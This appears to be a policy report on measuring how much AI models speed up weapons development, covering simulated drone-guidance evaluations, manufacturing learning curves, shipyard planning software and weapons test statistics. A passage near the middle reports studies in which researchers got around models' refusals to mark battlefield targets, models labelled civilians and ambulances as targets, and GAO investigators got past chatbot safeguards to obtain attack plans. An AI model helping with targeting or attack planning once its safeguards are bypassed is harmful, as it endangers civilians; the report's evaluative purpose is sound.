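The test with the most settings is terminal guidance, which means steering a drone into a vehicle over the last few hundred metres. Its nine settings differ in how the vehicle moves, how easy it is to see and what surrounds it, and the score is the share of launches that hit. In the second test, the drone drops three simulated weights on a target, and a flight succeeds if the median miss is at most five metres.

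| Simulated task | Opus 5 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 | Kimi K3 | Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance, parked and highly visible vehicle | 80% | 70% | 53% | 15% | 5% |
| Guidance, vehicle moving at road speed | 47% | 20% | 17% | 1.6% | 0% |
| Guidance, all nine settings together | 20% | 13% | 10% | 1.6% | 0.7% |
| Payload drop, still target | Nearly all | 92% | Nearly all | 83% | 92% |
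| Payload drop, target moving at about 3 m/s | 76% | 77% | 69% | 53% | Under half |
| Payload drop, weaving target in gusting wind | 28% | 4% | 7% | Almost none | Almost none |

In terminal guidance, Opus 5 was the only model to hit a vehicle that contrasted little with its background, and it did so on 8% of launches. No model consistently solved the settings with a camouflaged vehicle, an evasive vehicle or decoys.

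In the third test, models had to write software that flies a route while GPS is missing or false. With an accurate signal, every model except Sonnet 5 completed the route and typically stopped within a metre or two of the destination. When the signal dropped out, Opus 5 typically ended 15 to 20 metres away and got about a third of its flights within five metres. The two Mythos models ended just under 30 metres away, and Sonnet 5 and Kimi K3 ended more than 100 metres away. All the models did poorly when the false signal drifted slowly, and none succeeded in the hardest setting.

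The averages come from few trials. Terminal guidance had five trials of 12 launches in each setting, so Opus 5's 80% is 48 hits out of 60, against 42 for Mythos Preview. The 12 launches in a trial are not independent, because each uses a revision of the same software. A model could lose 12 hits in one trial that goes badly from the start, which is twice the gap between those two scores, so the order of the two best models in that setting may be luck. Luck is a much less likely explanation for the gap between either of them and Kimi K3, which hit nine times out of 60.

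The scoring also combines misses during development with misses by the finished software, which matter differently to someone who wants a working drone. A model that misses six times, finds the fault and then hits six times scores 50%, the same as a model whose software hits half the time throughout. Only the first model may have ended up with reliable software. The GPS test avoids this problem by giving the model 12 flights for development and then scoring the finished software on five new ones.

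Anthropic concludes that its three strongest models can write working software for every task and make it reliable in the easier and medium settings. The payload-drop scores support this. In terminal guidance, "reliable" overstates the result, since the best model missed a parked, highly visible vehicle on one launch in five.

### Where the drone tests fall on a weapon's path

The drone tests cover part of one of the eight stages between a requirement and a delivered weapon. The model receives the requirement in a written brief and designs software for a ready-made drone. The tests don't include building a prototype, setting up a production process, finding suppliers, making units in quantity or training crews.

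The tests include a loop of trial and correction that resembles the testing stage, but the simulator removes most of the time and work that real trials take. A real team has to prepare a drone, find somewhere to fly it, and recover or replace it. If each round took three days (an invented figure), 12 rounds would take 36 days however quickly a model rewrote the code. Small drones are cheap to fly, so the gap between simulated and real testing is narrower for them than it was for the Small Diameter Bomb, which needed special ranges and aircraft. The evaluators also fix the conditions and the number of launches, so the model decides what to change between launches but not which trials are worth running.

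Systems integration is missing for a similar reason. The simulated drone's parts already work together, so the model never has to find out why two machines from different suppliers don't. Such incompatibility was one of the problems that slowed the Small Diameter Bomb on its successive aircraft.

How well a simulated test predicts AI's effect on fielding depends on what a group lacks. The test might predict the whole effect fairly well for a group that has enough working drones and trained operators and lacks only software, but not for a group without drones or the means to make them. Evaluators cannot tell from the scores which situation a group is in.

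Anthropic's team states that "we do not measure uplift directly". It says that in many cases both low-resource groups and states are likely to face material constraints, such as access to materials and manufacturing equipment. It describes "understanding if and how AI models help overcome these constraints" as a critical task for future research.

Direct measurement would need a comparison with people. The team's test of locating photographs includes one, with skilled players of GeoGuessr, an online game in which people guess where a picture was taken. The median error was 37 km for Mythos Preview and 151 km for the best players. The comparison is rough because the players worked from different images and could look around the scene. The team reports no human score for the drone tests. A fair comparison there would give engineers the same brief and the same 12 launches, with some using a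 model and others only their usual tools.

### Why Anthropic thinks the drone tests are useful

Anthropic's team concedes that nothing substitutes for hardware tests when equipment has to work on a battlefield, but it gives two reasons for publishing simulated results. First, Anthropic's misuse investigators have found real actors successfully using models for this kind of work, so the team does not need a simulator to show that the danger exists. Second, the tests separate weak models from strong ones, and they can still measure further progress because every model failed the hardest settings.

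The drone tests are useful for tracking what models can do. Except for payload drops on a still target, they are far from the point where every model scores 100% and improvement no longer shows. Repeating them with each new model would show how quickly software design ability is growing and how far open-weight models are behind. Because the number of launches is fixed, the tests also measure whether a model learns from few trials, which matters when trials are expensive.

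The team also argues that the scores are "a floor rather than a ceiling", because the models had no internet, no library of complete solutions to reuse and no human partner studying the flight data, and a motivated person would have all three. The argument is convincing for simulated software. The team says the weaker models were held back mostly by mistakes that a human partner with web research and real tests could help correct.

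The scores could overstate or understate real performance. The simulated images are much simpler than real ones, which makes the task easier. But vehicles are also easier to hide in a simulation, and real drones may carry better cameras than the one in the test.

The scores also don't establish a minimum uplift. A model with a perfect score might save no time for a state whose engineers already write software that passes every setting. Anthropic notes that some fielded systems already automate part of the guidance task by other means.

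Anthropic also has an interest in how people read the results. It designed the tests, ran them on its own models and one competitor's, and used the findings to argue for keeping an advantage in advanced chips over China. That interest doesn't justify dismissing the results, which make Anthropic's own models look more dangerous than the competitor's. Andon Labs, another testing company, provides some outside support, having found that models are getting better at writing software that makes a drone follow a target.

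### Six things a dangerous-capability test should measure

In the CSIS paper arguing for starting from a particular actor, Carter Musheno compares the danger of a capability to climbing a ladder towards a gate. The gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor, and the ladder is everything the actor can use to get there. The actor baseline supplies the first rungs, and a model can add others, such as information, code and plans. The number of rungs still missing matters as much as the new ones.

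Musheno proposes six measures for tests that would capture this. The drone tests supply none of them in full.

| Proposed measure | What the drone tests supply |
|---|---|
| The harmful outcome and the threshold under evaluation | In part. A hit or a near miss is a clear outcome, but for software in a simulation. No score counts as the point at which harm becomes feasible. |
| The actor, and what that actor already has | No. The model works alone. Anthropic discusses small groups and states, but tests neither. |
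| The bottleneck that the model removes or weakens | In part. The tests show that models can do some work that used to need scarce experts. They do not show that a shortage of experts was holding anyone back. |
| The resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise | No. The scores measure how reliable the simulated software is, without comparing it to what an actor would have had anyway. |
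| The human interventions and physical constraints that remain | In part. Anthropic names materials, manufacturing equipment and hardware testing, but does not measure them. |
| Whether the same capability may also strengthen the defence | No. The GPS test shows how well simulated interference works against the software, but not whether models help defenders. |

The second and fourth measures matter most for fielding, because nobody can calculate uplift without them. Musheno recommends that the US centre work with other agencies, national laboratories and independent experts on actor-specific tests. These would compare what novices, experts, organisations and states achieve with and without a model. TRAINS already brings together several of the agencies he names.

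His fifth measure is the hardest to assess with a benchmark. An evaluator can list the physical constraints that remain, as Anthropic does, but counting them does not show how long each would take to overcome.

AI's effect on the speed of fielding is easier to assess for cyber attacks, because the software is the weapon. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains why the company placed a model at its Critical cyber threshold in September 2026. Given suitable tools and access, the model can find previously unknown flaws and work out how to exploit them in a wide range of strongly defended systems without step-by-step human direction. These abilities cover much of what a working attack requires, while writing drone software covers far less of what fielding a drone requires.

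### Ability and willingness are separate measurements

Capability tests measure what a model can do, while refusal tests measure what it will do when asked. *Frontier models have few guardrails around autonomous weapons*, published in November 2026 by Vals AI, a company that benchmarks AI models, reports tests of the second kind. The researchers asked leading models to mark targets in satellite photographs and images from simulated battlefields, and to report whether people were visible in a survey that led to simulated strikes. The models seldom refused, and when they did, the researchers could usually get around the refusal. Classifiers, which screen requests automatically, never blocked the researchers. In the drone scenes, the models often marked civilians, ambulances and surrendering soldiers as targets.

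The researchers did not set out to measure targeting accuracy and did not establish how effective the models would be in a real weapon. Whether a model agrees to mark targets does not show how well it would do so. Their results are evidence about safeguards, and provide little evidence about whether anybody would field a weapon sooner.

Anthropic says it has introduced classifiers to detect and block requests related to weapons development. This does not necessarily conflict with what Vals AI found, since identifying targets in images is a different task from designing a weapon.

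Some assessments combine the two measurements. The DualChem results cover both how accurately models answered and whether they answered at all. Models mostly kept answering even when they recognised that a question might have a harmful use. MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing* (2026) reports that GAO investigators covertly tested four chatbots, got past the safeguards on all of them and judged the resulting attack plans largely viable, though they could check only what was safe to test.

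Uplift studies can mislead if they combine a model's capability with the effect of its safeguards and don't report each separately. If people in a study use a model that refuses half their requests, the study might find little uplift even though the same model would help a great deal without its safeguards. Developers often give the US centre models with reduced or removed safeguards so that testers can see the full capability. These tests show the most that a user could get from the model, while tests of the public version show what an ordinary user gets today.

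The difference is smaller for open-weight models. Someone who has downloaded Kimi K3 can alter it, and the developer cannot later withdraw access or add a filter. For such models, capability measured without safeguards is the more relevant figure.

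## Measuring help with manufacturing engineering

Anthropic's drone tests began with a drone that already worked. Fielding a weapon in quantity also takes manufacturing engineering, which is working out how to build the same thing repeatedly. Manufacturing Readiness Levels only rank progress in that work, so a study of how much AI helps needs other measures.

### From a drawing to a production line

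A harmless product, such as an aluminium housing for a water pump, goes through the same steps as a weapon part. Production engineers start with a process plan, which lists the operations in order and gives the machine, cutting tool and settings for each. They write the machining code that moves the cutter and design the tooling, including the fixtures that clamp each housing in the same position and the gauges that check it. They also write an inspection plan, which covers the dimensions to measure, how often to measure them, and what to do with a part that fails.

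Before a manufacturer accepts deliveries of parts from an outside supplier, it qualifies the supplier by measuring sample parts and checking the supplier's process. The factory then runs a small pilot batch. After that, engineers spend months or years raising output and yield (the share of good units), mostly by finding out why units fail and which station slows the others.

| Step | Text, code and geometry that a model can work on | What needs machines, materials or practised hands |
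|---|---|---|
| Process plan | Order of operations, tools, settings, machining code | Trial cuts in the real metal |
| Tooling | Drawings of fixtures and gauges | Making the fixtures and adjusting them until parts stop shifting |
| Inspection | Inspection plan, analysis of measurements | Measuring parts, keeping instruments accurate |
| Supplier qualification | Finding suppliers, writing specifications, checking certificates | Making and testing samples, visiting the factory |
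| Raising yield and output | Searching defect records for causes, rescheduling work | Altering machines, retraining staff, running more units |

A model could help with every step in the table, but each step ends with the physical check in the right-hand column, such as a trial cut or a sample. A good model therefore saves time only if people were waiting for the paperwork rather than for that check.

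### Three outcomes to measure

The time from frozen design to first accepted unit covers most of the early steps. A design is frozen when engineers can no longer change it without formal approval, and a unit is accepted when it passes the customer's inspection. One weakness of this measure is that a skilled fitter can file and shim a single unit until it passes, which is not a workable method for factory production.

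First-pass yield is the share of units that pass every inspection the first time, without repair. It is sensitive to small improvements in each operation because errors accumulate over a long process. If a unit goes through 40 operations and each is done correctly 99% of the time, independently of the others, about 67% of units pass. Raising the success rate of each operation to 99.5% increases that to about 82%. The same inspector should judge the factories with and without AI, because a team can also raise its first-pass yield by inspecting less strictly.

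The third measure is the number of units accepted per month, one year after the first accepted unit. Counting the year from the design freeze would credit a factory twice for starting production early. Of the three measures, this one comes closest to what a military wants, but it takes the longest to collect.

### A cheaper first unit or a steeper learning curve

Workers usually need fewer hours for each unit as they gain experience, and a standard formula describes the fall:

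hours(n) = a·n^(−b)

Here a is the labour hours for the first unit, n is the unit's place in the sequence and b sets how fast the hours fall. On an "80% curve", every doubling of n multiplies the hours by 0.8, which makes b about 0.32. The 64th unit comes after six doublings. If the first unit took 1,000 hours, the 64th takes 1,000 × 0.8⁶, or about 262. On a 75% curve, b is about 0.42 and the 64th unit takes about 178 hours.

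AI might lower a, the hours needed to build the first unit, by improving process plans and machining code. By speeding the diagnosis of defects, it might also increase b, so that hours per unit fall more steeply. In the invented figures below, the lower value of a is 679 hours, chosen so that both kinds of help give the same result at the 64th unit.

| Labour hours | No AI (80% curve) | Steeper curve (75%) | Cheaper first unit (80% curve) |
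|---|---|---|---|
| 1st unit | 1,000 | 1,000 | 679 |
| 8th unit | 512 | 422 | 348 |
| 64th unit | 262 | 178 | 178 |
| 256th unit | 168 | 100 | 114 |
| First 64 units together | 23,900 | 18,400 | 16,200 |

A study that timed only the first unit would miss a steeper learning curve, and one that timed only the 64th could not distinguish a steeper curve from lower first-unit labour. Forecasts of a weapons programme should separate the two because lower first-unit labour saves more labour in total until roughly the 275th unit. It therefore matters more to an actor who wants a few dozen weapons, while the steeper curve matters more to one who wants thousands.

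To separate a lower starting point from faster learning, researchers would plot hours against unit number with logarithmic scales on both axes. Fewer hours on the first unit would move the whole line down, and faster learning would make it steeper. Researchers would need a fairly long run of units to see the change in slope, because by the fourth unit the 80% and 75% curves differ by only 12% (640 hours against 563), which ordinary variation between workers could hide. The slope alone can also mislead, because if a model catches mistakes before production starts, the factory has less left to learn, and its curve may look flatter even though every unit takes fewer hours.

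### Parts and machining code on a computer

Most measurements so far come from tests run entirely on a computer. In one group of tests, AI models build the three-dimensional computer-aided design (CAD) model from which a factory works. *RealCADBench* (2026), from the Chinese industrial supplier JD Industrial, drew its tasks from 19 categories of factory-automation parts and reported results on 1,770 tasks. The AI models worked from written descriptions, engineering drawings, photographs or rendered images. The six largest wrote code that ran between 57% and 81% of the time, depending on the model. The overlap between their shapes and the correct solid ranged from 0.28 to 0.54, where 1 is a perfect match. Common errors included missing fine structures and misplaced components in assemblies.

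Factories need more than a close match in shape. *CADEngBench* (2026) also checked whether parts met engineering requirements and behaved correctly when someone changed a dimension. Models sometimes produced code that ran but broke the intent of the design, and assemblies that looked plausible but didn't join where the original parts did. Production engineers constantly change dimensions, often to make a part easier to clamp or cut, so these failures matter more to them than a low score for appearance.

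AI models have quickly become better at writing machining code. In tests that *Knowledge Graph Fusion with Large Language Models* (2025) reviews, GPT-4 could write correct code only for simple operations such as drilling, and needed a lot of help from the user. By November 2026 GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's flagship model, could write programs for a finished part that left 94.3% of its surface within 0.1 mm of the design, averaged over 99 parts. That figure comes from *MillBill* (2026), whose Russian developers compared several systems on 100 parts from a public library. They simulated the cutting and did not machine the parts.

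In MillBill, a language model small enough to run locally chooses the operations, tools and cutting settings, and conventional software does all the geometry. Together they scored 97.4%. When the developers replaced the language model's plan with a standard one, the same software scored 97.0%. The model therefore added less than half a percentage point, making 43 parts better and 23 worse. When the same small model worked alone and wrote its own geometry code, it scored 7.9%, lower than the 10.6% for an uncut block of metal.

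Uplift here depends heavily on the actor baseline. A workshop that already has good machining software would gain very little from MillBill's language model. A workshop without it could get most of the same capability from a general-purpose agent like GPT-6 Astra, though it could also download MillBill's code for free. The comparison is a little unfair to the general agents, which had a budget of $2 a part and no feedback on their programs, while MillBill could build, check and correct each part up to three times. With a single build, MillBill scored 95.6%, so feedback accounts for more than half of its lead over GPT-6 Astra.

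The score averages surface area, so it does not measure yield. An inspector who finds one hole in the wrong place rejects the whole part. The simulation also leaves out clamping, vibration, tool wear and threads, which require much of a machinist's skill. MillBill took about 16 minutes a part, but the developers did not time a human programmer on the same parts, so the time saved is unknown. If the result carried over to real metal, it would mostly reduce the hours needed for the first unit. It would have less effect on the slope of the learning curve, which depends on what happens after the first parts are made.

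Evidence from working factories is scarce. *Can AI Agents Help Robotic Engineers?* (2026) calls the evidence on productivity with the newest AI tools "limited and inconclusive", and notes that researchers tried an earlier system for industrial control only on a model factory.

### Novices in a cleanroom

*Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is one of the few studies that measured physical output. It tested the agentic-physical experimentation (APEX) system in a Harvard cleanroom where people make tiny devices on silicon wafers. The user wears a mixed-reality headset. AI models use video from its cameras to identify the user's current step, compare it with recordings of experts and display the next instruction or a warning.

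The team compared experienced users, novices with APEX and novices with only the equipment manual. In an etching procedure, the novices with the manual often failed to finish, while those with APEX worked about as productively as a typical experienced user within a single session. In spin-coating, which spreads a thin film over a wafer, the novices with APEX reached the target thickness range on their first attempt. The others produced broken films or films far from the target thickness. APEX also recognised four kinds of deliberate error with an average accuracy of 96%. It helped researchers find the right coating settings with two measurements, compared with twelve for a full search.

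That first film within range is close to a first-pass yield, which makes APEX stronger evidence than any simulated score. But the study is very small. Its plots distinguish the people in each group with one solid and one dashed line, which suggests about two per group, and the film measurements come from different spots on the same wafer. Comparing the system with a manual alone also makes it look more helpful than it would against normal training, because a new cleanroom user usually learns from an experienced colleague. Lin and colleagues measured how well novices did in single procedures, not how many devices the cleanroom could make each month. Several co-authors work for the company that wrote the headset software, and the senior author co-founded three companies, one of them called AIScientists.

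APEX uses models from 2025, so a current version would probably do better. APEX lets a beginner start further along the learning curve, but the experiment was too short to show whether an experienced crew would also improve faster with it.

### Planning time at American shipyards

The largest claims about AI in weapons manufacturing come from submarine construction. The U.S. Navy's *Navy Invests $448 Million in AI and Autonomy to Accelerate Shipbuilding* (December 2025) announced Ship OS, which uses Palantir software to combine shipyard and supplier records, find bottlenecks and speed up planning. The Navy said that in a pilot at General Dynamics Electric Boat, one of the two American yards that build nuclear submarines, the software cut schedule planning from 160 hours of manual work to under 10 minutes. It also said the software cut material reviews at Portsmouth Naval Shipyard, which repairs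 submarines, from weeks to under an hour.

Both figures are the Navy's own, and neither counts submarines. The Navy's shipbuilding plan of May 2026 repeated them but reported no gain in output, according to Army Recognition's *U.S. Navy Deploys Artificial Intelligence System*. Gossrow's *U.S. Submarine Industrial Base Cuts Delays by 40%* (2026) reports that American submarine construction took nearly 29 million hours in 2026. By a rough calculation, Ship OS would have to replace about 1,800 planning tasks a year, each taking 160 hours, to save even 1% of that. Larger gains would have to come from better schedules that leave fewer workers waiting for missing parts, and these would appear as more finished work per hour, which planning hours alone don't measure.

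Submarine output may be rising, but the evidence does not link the rise to Ship OS. Blueconomy's *Stati Uniti, +30% nella produzione di sottomarini nucleari* (2026) reports that Electric Boat claims 30% more production and productivity than a year earlier, and credits investment in infrastructure, automation and staff. The company had hired about 6,000 skilled workers and expected to reach 8,000 by the end of the year. If output and productivity had both risen by 30%, the hours worked would have stayed the same, yet total construction hours across the industry rose about 30%, from 22 million to nearly 29 million. The two figures cover different sets of yards, but the industry is most likely doing more work mainly because more people are working.

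Counting completed submarines is a better measure, but it takes longer. The Congressional Research Service's *Navy Virginia-Class Submarine Program and AUKUS Submarine Project* (2025) reports that the Navy's attack submarines have been built at a rate of about 1.2 a year since 2022, although the Navy had been ordering two a year. Gossrow reports that two entered service in early 2026 and that two more were due within a couple of months of November. All four were under construction years before Ship OS began, so even on-time delivery would be weak evidence that it sped up production.

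The Navy also reported a large fall in submarine maintenance delays. The Vanguard USA's *Navy Says Submarine Maintenance Delays Fell Over 40% in FY26* (2026) reports that Vice Admiral Rob Gaucher, who runs the Navy's submarine programmes, attributed much of the fall to earlier spending on spare parts. It also found that two outlets had reported different figures from the same speech. Seapower's *HII Details Strategy to Increase Shipbuilding Pace for U.S. Navy* describes wage rises at HII's Newport News, the other nuclear yard, and a plan to outsource more than two million hours of work in 2026, 178% more than in 2024. With so many changes at once, a simple before-and-after comparison cannot isolate the software's effect.

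The contract may eventually produce better data. Palantir's pay depends partly on the software's measured impact, according to DefenseScoop's *How the new Navy-Palantir ‘ShipOS’ partnership is informed by Project Maven* (2025). This gives the Navy a reason to keep careful records and Palantir an interest in which measure is used. Mike Gallagher, who leads Palantir's defence business, told Breaking Defense (2025) that the initial contract would last two years and aim to reach 100 suppliers, after which the companies would pay to keep the software running. "We have to prove the value," he said. If the suppliers do pay, that will be more convincing evidence that the software helps than the planning figures are, though still indirect.

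### Whether capacity matters more than engineering

Many people in the defence industry would object that factories make too few weapons because they lack machines, explosives and skilled workers, none of which a better process plan supplies. DVIDS's *Shattering Bottlenecks*, a Navy article about submarine parts, gives this view some support. It explains that building two classes of submarine at once has stretched casting and forging to their limits, on top of existing shortages of workers.

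The objection is right about a plant that already runs at full capacity and wastes little, because engineering help can raise its output only by reducing that waste. If a foundry pours 100 castings a month and 60 are good, perfect yield would raise its output by two-thirds without a new furnace. A foundry with 95 good castings would gain only about 5%. An explosives plant that runs day and night with little waste is like the second foundry, so no model will raise its output much.

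Engineering can also change which capacity a factory needs. The same Navy article reports that 3D printing cut the waiting time for some critical submarine components by up to 70%, because they no longer had to wait for a casting or forging. Each part needed a new process and evidence that the printed version met the Navy's requirements. Much of this work involves text and geometry, followed by physical tests. Likewise, a headset that brings novices' performance closer to that of experienced workers could relieve a shortage of skilled labour if results like APEX's hold for welding and machining, which nobody has shown. GAO blames American shipbuilding's long-running problems on both outdated design practices and the lack of a strategic approach to capacity.

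A trial could test whether engineering or production capacity limits output by varying AI access and capacity separately. Suppose similar pump factories each make 100 accepted units a month. Researchers give some the AI model but no new machines, staff or materials, some an extra machine and crew but no AI, some both, and the rest neither. If AI alone raises output to 130, engineering was limiting output. If AI cuts planning time and the hours spent on the first unit but output stays near 100, while the extra machine and crew raise it to 140, capacity was the limit.

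The factories that get both AI and the machine matter most for a forecast. If AI alone adds nothing, the machine alone raises output to 140, and the two together raise it to 190, then AI adds 50 once the machine is installed. A state that is already building factories would then gain more from AI than today's output figures suggest.

The Navy cannot connect 100 suppliers to Ship OS on the same day, so it could run a cheaper version of the comparison during the rollout. If it chose the order at random, it could use the suppliers still waiting to estimate what would have happened without the software. It would need to count the parts accepted from each firm every month and record any new machines or hiring there. Keel, a parts maker that the Navy selected for the initial deployment, has announced that it will use Palantir's software in its operations, but has not published its output before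 or after.

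## Measuring help with test planning

Test teams have to find out whether a weapon works before and during mass production. Test planning means deciding which trials to run, how many and in what order, and learning from the results. Most of this is reading, calculating and writing, so an AI model could plausibly help with all of it. This help is hard to measure because a team can always finish sooner by testing less.

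### What tests are for, and why they take so long

Weapons programs run tests to find faults, demonstrate reliability and win approval. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) distinguishes developmental tests, which contractors and the government run to improve the design, from operational tests, which the government runs before full-rate production. One test flight can serve several purposes, so Pentagon policy encourages developmental and operational testers to share data and plan together.

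The trial itself is often the shortest part of testing. The team first writes a test plan and a hazard analysis, which others review for safety. The team also books a range that other programmes want and installs instruments to record the trial. If a trial destroys the weapon, the team needs a new unit for every shot. After a failure, engineers have to find the cause, repair or redesign the part, and repeat much of the preparation. AI could shorten the writing and perhaps the search for the cause, but it can't supply another test unit or an earlier date at the range.

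### How many shots a standard demands

For a weapon that either works or fails when fired, a short formula gives the smallest number of shots that can demonstrate a given reliability. If each shot succeeds with probability R, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is Rⁿ. Testers want that chance to be small for a weapon that falls short of the standard, so that luck seldom lets it through. Setting Rⁿ equal to 1 − C, where C is the confidence level, and solving for n gives

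n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

rounded up to a whole shot. At 80% confidence, a weapon below the standard would pass at most one time in five.

| Reliability to demonstrate | Shots at 80% confidence, no failures | Shots at 95% confidence, no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3 | 5 |
| 90% | 16 | 29 |
| 95% | 32 | 59 |
| 99% | 161 | 299 |

A technical report from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) gives the same relation and points out that a single result fits any number of pairs of reliability and confidence. Five successes in five shots, for example, demonstrate 87% reliability at 50% confidence, 72% at 80% and 55% at 95%, so a claim about reliability means little without its confidence level.

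The required reliability determines much of the test time. Suppose a team can fire once a week and needs four weeks to plan. Demonstrating 50% reliability would take seven weeks in all, and demonstrating 99% would take 165 weeks. If a model cut the planning to a day, the 50% demonstration would take less than half as long, while the 99% demonstration would finish about 2% sooner. The model's uplift is therefore much larger for an actor who will accept an unreliable weapon.

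These figures are minimums, because they assume that nothing fails. A weapon that works exactly 90% of the time has only a 19% chance of 16 successes in a row, so it would usually fail a test of the standard it meets. Statisticians call this the producer's risk. The consumer's risk is that a weapon below the standard passes. Allowing one failure lowers the producer's risk but raises the minimum from 16 shots to 29. A more reliable weapon also tends to finish testing sooner, since one that works 99% of the time has an 85% chance of passing the 16-shot test. Help with design can therefore save test time, even if the model isn't used for test planning.

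Some weapons also have to keep working for a stated time. The SDB II guided bomb, for example, had to average 250 hours between failures. If failures come at a constant rate, about 400 hours of testing without one would demonstrate this at 80% confidence. The bomb's engineers tested for more than five times as long because they were finding and correcting faults along the way. For a new weapon, the speed of this work may matter more than the final demonstration.

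### Why American weapons testing is slow

In 2019 GAO found that 82 major American programmes expected to take 10 years on average to deliver an initial capability. The average has since passed 12 years, although the Pentagon rewrote its acquisition policy in 2020 to emphasise speed. Programme offices often attribute delays to problems found in testing.

GAO calls testing the "canary in the coal mine" and thinks it often gets blamed for earlier mistakes. Officials start a programme with optimistic assumptions about how the weapon will perform, and tests later show those assumptions were wrong. The Department of Defense and the Navy still complained that a draft of GAO's report unfairly cited testing as a cause of delay. GAO replied that it had not meant to, and clarified that the delays have several causes, including technical problems that programmes discover late.

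This dispute affects how a study should count time. If a test reveals a design fault that takes two years to correct, a record of time by stage will count those two years as testing. A better test plan might have revealed the fault earlier, when it was cheaper to correct, but engineers would still have had to correct it.

Other delays come from the way the Pentagon organises testing. Air Force testers rely on acquisition officials to obtain a contractor's data and computer models, and in some cases the negotiations took an extra year. The acquisition strategy for the T-7A trainer jet did not provide for timely access to the data or the models. Air Force officials also said that, historically, testers did not usually share their findings until the final report was signed, so engineers started fixing faults late. In nearly half the programmes GAO examined, officials had not asked testers for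 advice on the acquisition strategy.

A model could write the final report faster, but sharing the raw findings on the day of the test would save the same time without AI. Better planning won't overcome a contractor's reluctance to hand over data, because that is a commercial matter.

GAO made 13 recommendations, mainly that programmes should involve testers early, test in repeated short cycles using virtual models, and get regular feedback from users. The department agreed with seven and partly agreed with five. The Navy rejected the remaining one, on formal agreements with users, because it thought its existing policy was enough.

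The Pentagon is also reducing oversight. In May 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered DOT&E, the operational test office, to drop any functions that the law does not require and to cut its civilian staff. Schmidt and Guertin (2025), in *The Pentagon's Software Revolution and Its Testing Dilemma*, say its resources were cut by 80%. They were the office's last two directors, so they know its work well but are also defending it. A second memorandum, in November 2025, called for modern test infrastructure, fewer test requirements and less oversight. Lighter rules could speed up American testing without any help from AI.

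### Choosing trials and reusing old ones

A good plan gets more information from each trial. Suppose a chemical process has three settings, each with three possible levels. Trying every combination takes 27 experiments, while a standard Box-Behnken design covers the range with 13 and a few repeats. *A Chromatographic Process Design and Optimization Platform Powered by Large Language Models* (2026) describes an AI agent that produces such designs on request, in a system for processing ginkgo leaf extract. Statistical software has done the same for decades, so a team with a statistician would gain little, though a team that would otherwise change one setting at a time could gain more.

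The comparison therefore needs a strong baseline. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (2026) recommends testing a language model's assumptions about an experiment against a conventional Gaussian-process model on the same data. A Gaussian process is a statistical method that predicts results between the points already tried and estimates the uncertainty of those predictions, which helps researchers choose the next point. APEX, the headset system in the previous section, needed far fewer measurements than a full search, but a Gaussian process might have done so too.

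The measure of help with test planning is the number of trials a team needs to predict the product's behaviour to a stated accuracy. Evaluators should check that accuracy on trials that neither the model nor the team has seen.

A team can also fire fewer new shots by counting old ones. *Assurance for sample size determination in reliability demonstration testing* (Wilson and Farrow, 2019) describes how earlier statisticians used past observations this way. In the simplest version, a team that needs 16 successes and already has eight from earlier trials fires only eight more shots. If officials count each old success as half a shot because the design has since changed, the team fires 12.

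Some proposals would extend this to simulated trials. In a later paper, *The Pentagon's Revolution in Software-Defined Warfare and Its Testing Dilemma* (2026), Schmidt, Guertin and a colleague suggest that validated evidence from developmental tests should count towards operational findings, and that AI should generate test cases and scenarios. They warn that virtual models can produce over-optimistic results unless testers check them against reality, and that simulation cannot yet fully replace live trials.

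Virtual models already help with some tests. The Army's test command has modelled its vehicle ranges, so it can vary the weather and run many more trials than the real ranges allow. GAO's *Navy Shipbuilding* (2026) says that digital twins could let the Navy correct some problems before live tests, but the Navy has no cohesive plan for building and maintaining the twins.

Few weapons programmes are ready to replace live shots with digital models. In its 2026 annual assessment, GAO found that four of 48 programmes had or planned a digital twin that met its standards, and that four had tested or planned to test a complete digital prototype in a digital setting. At least 30 of 41 had tested or planned to test a physical prototype in realistic conditions, but only five planned to connect it to a digital twin or a similar shared record. An Army air-defence programme said that such models take significant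 time to build and validate, and need money and skilled staff at the start. In December 2025, Congress ordered each military department to set standards for digital engineering, including its use in testing.

For reused data and simulation, the measure is the number of live shots needed to demonstrate a stated reliability at a constant consumer's risk. The time spent building and validating the virtual model should also be counted. Otherwise a programme could report saving ten shots but leave out the year it spent on the model that replaced them.

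### Writing the test documents

Few measured results exist for AI in weapons test planning, and most concern paperwork. *From weeks to minutes* (Cloys), an article from the Air Force Test Center, describes the AI Flight Test Assistant, which drafts test plans, hazard analyses and reports from documents that engineers upload. One tester used it to draft the measures for an operational test in less than two hours, with under five minutes of the tester's time at the start, compared with more than 20 hours by hand. Another user built a tool that drafts a rough cost estimate in under a minute, a job that used to take several people hours. More than 800 people were trying the system.

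These are the Air Force's own examples, and the times are for first drafts. Engineers still review, edit and validate everything, and the article does not report how long that takes or whether any aircraft flew sooner. The review can be substantial. The Air Current, an aviation news service, reports that an aerospace certification paperwork tool from the Swiss start-up Xcert AI gives usable results about half the time, which the company presents as a selling point because experts remain in charge.

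Suppose an expert spends four hours reviewing each draft, and half the drafts are so poor that someone has to spend the usual 20 hours writing the document from scratch. The average is 4 + 0.5 × 20, or 14 hours. This saves 30% of the time, although the draft took 90% less time than writing by hand.

Even that saving brings a test forward only if the range has an earlier date free. The right measures are therefore the days between the decision to run a test and the first trial, and the hours experts spent on review. Drafting time is worth recording mainly to explain the result.

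### From a failure to a verified fix

A capable model may save the most time in diagnosing failures. Engineers have to search flight data, drawings, maintenance records and earlier test reports for a cause, and a model can read all of them quickly. The measure is the number of days from a failure until the repaired product passes the trial it failed.

The measurement has to run until a retest confirms the fix, because timing only the diagnosis would reward quick wrong answers. In another invented case, engineers take ten days to diagnose a fault and are right 80% of the time, and each repair and retest takes 21 days. If a wrong diagnosis sends them back to the start with the same odds, a verified fix takes an average of 31/0.8, or about 39 days. With a model that answers in one day but is right only half the time, the average is 22/0.5, or 44 days. If the model were also right 80% of the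 time, the average would be about 28 days.

The engineers without AI should still have their normal methods. *DOT&E Reliability Course* (Warner, Avery and colleagues, 2016) teaches Pentagon test officials to compare a weapon with older systems, estimate how much its reliability could still improve and analyse failures by subsystem. A model might add little for a team that already does all of this well.

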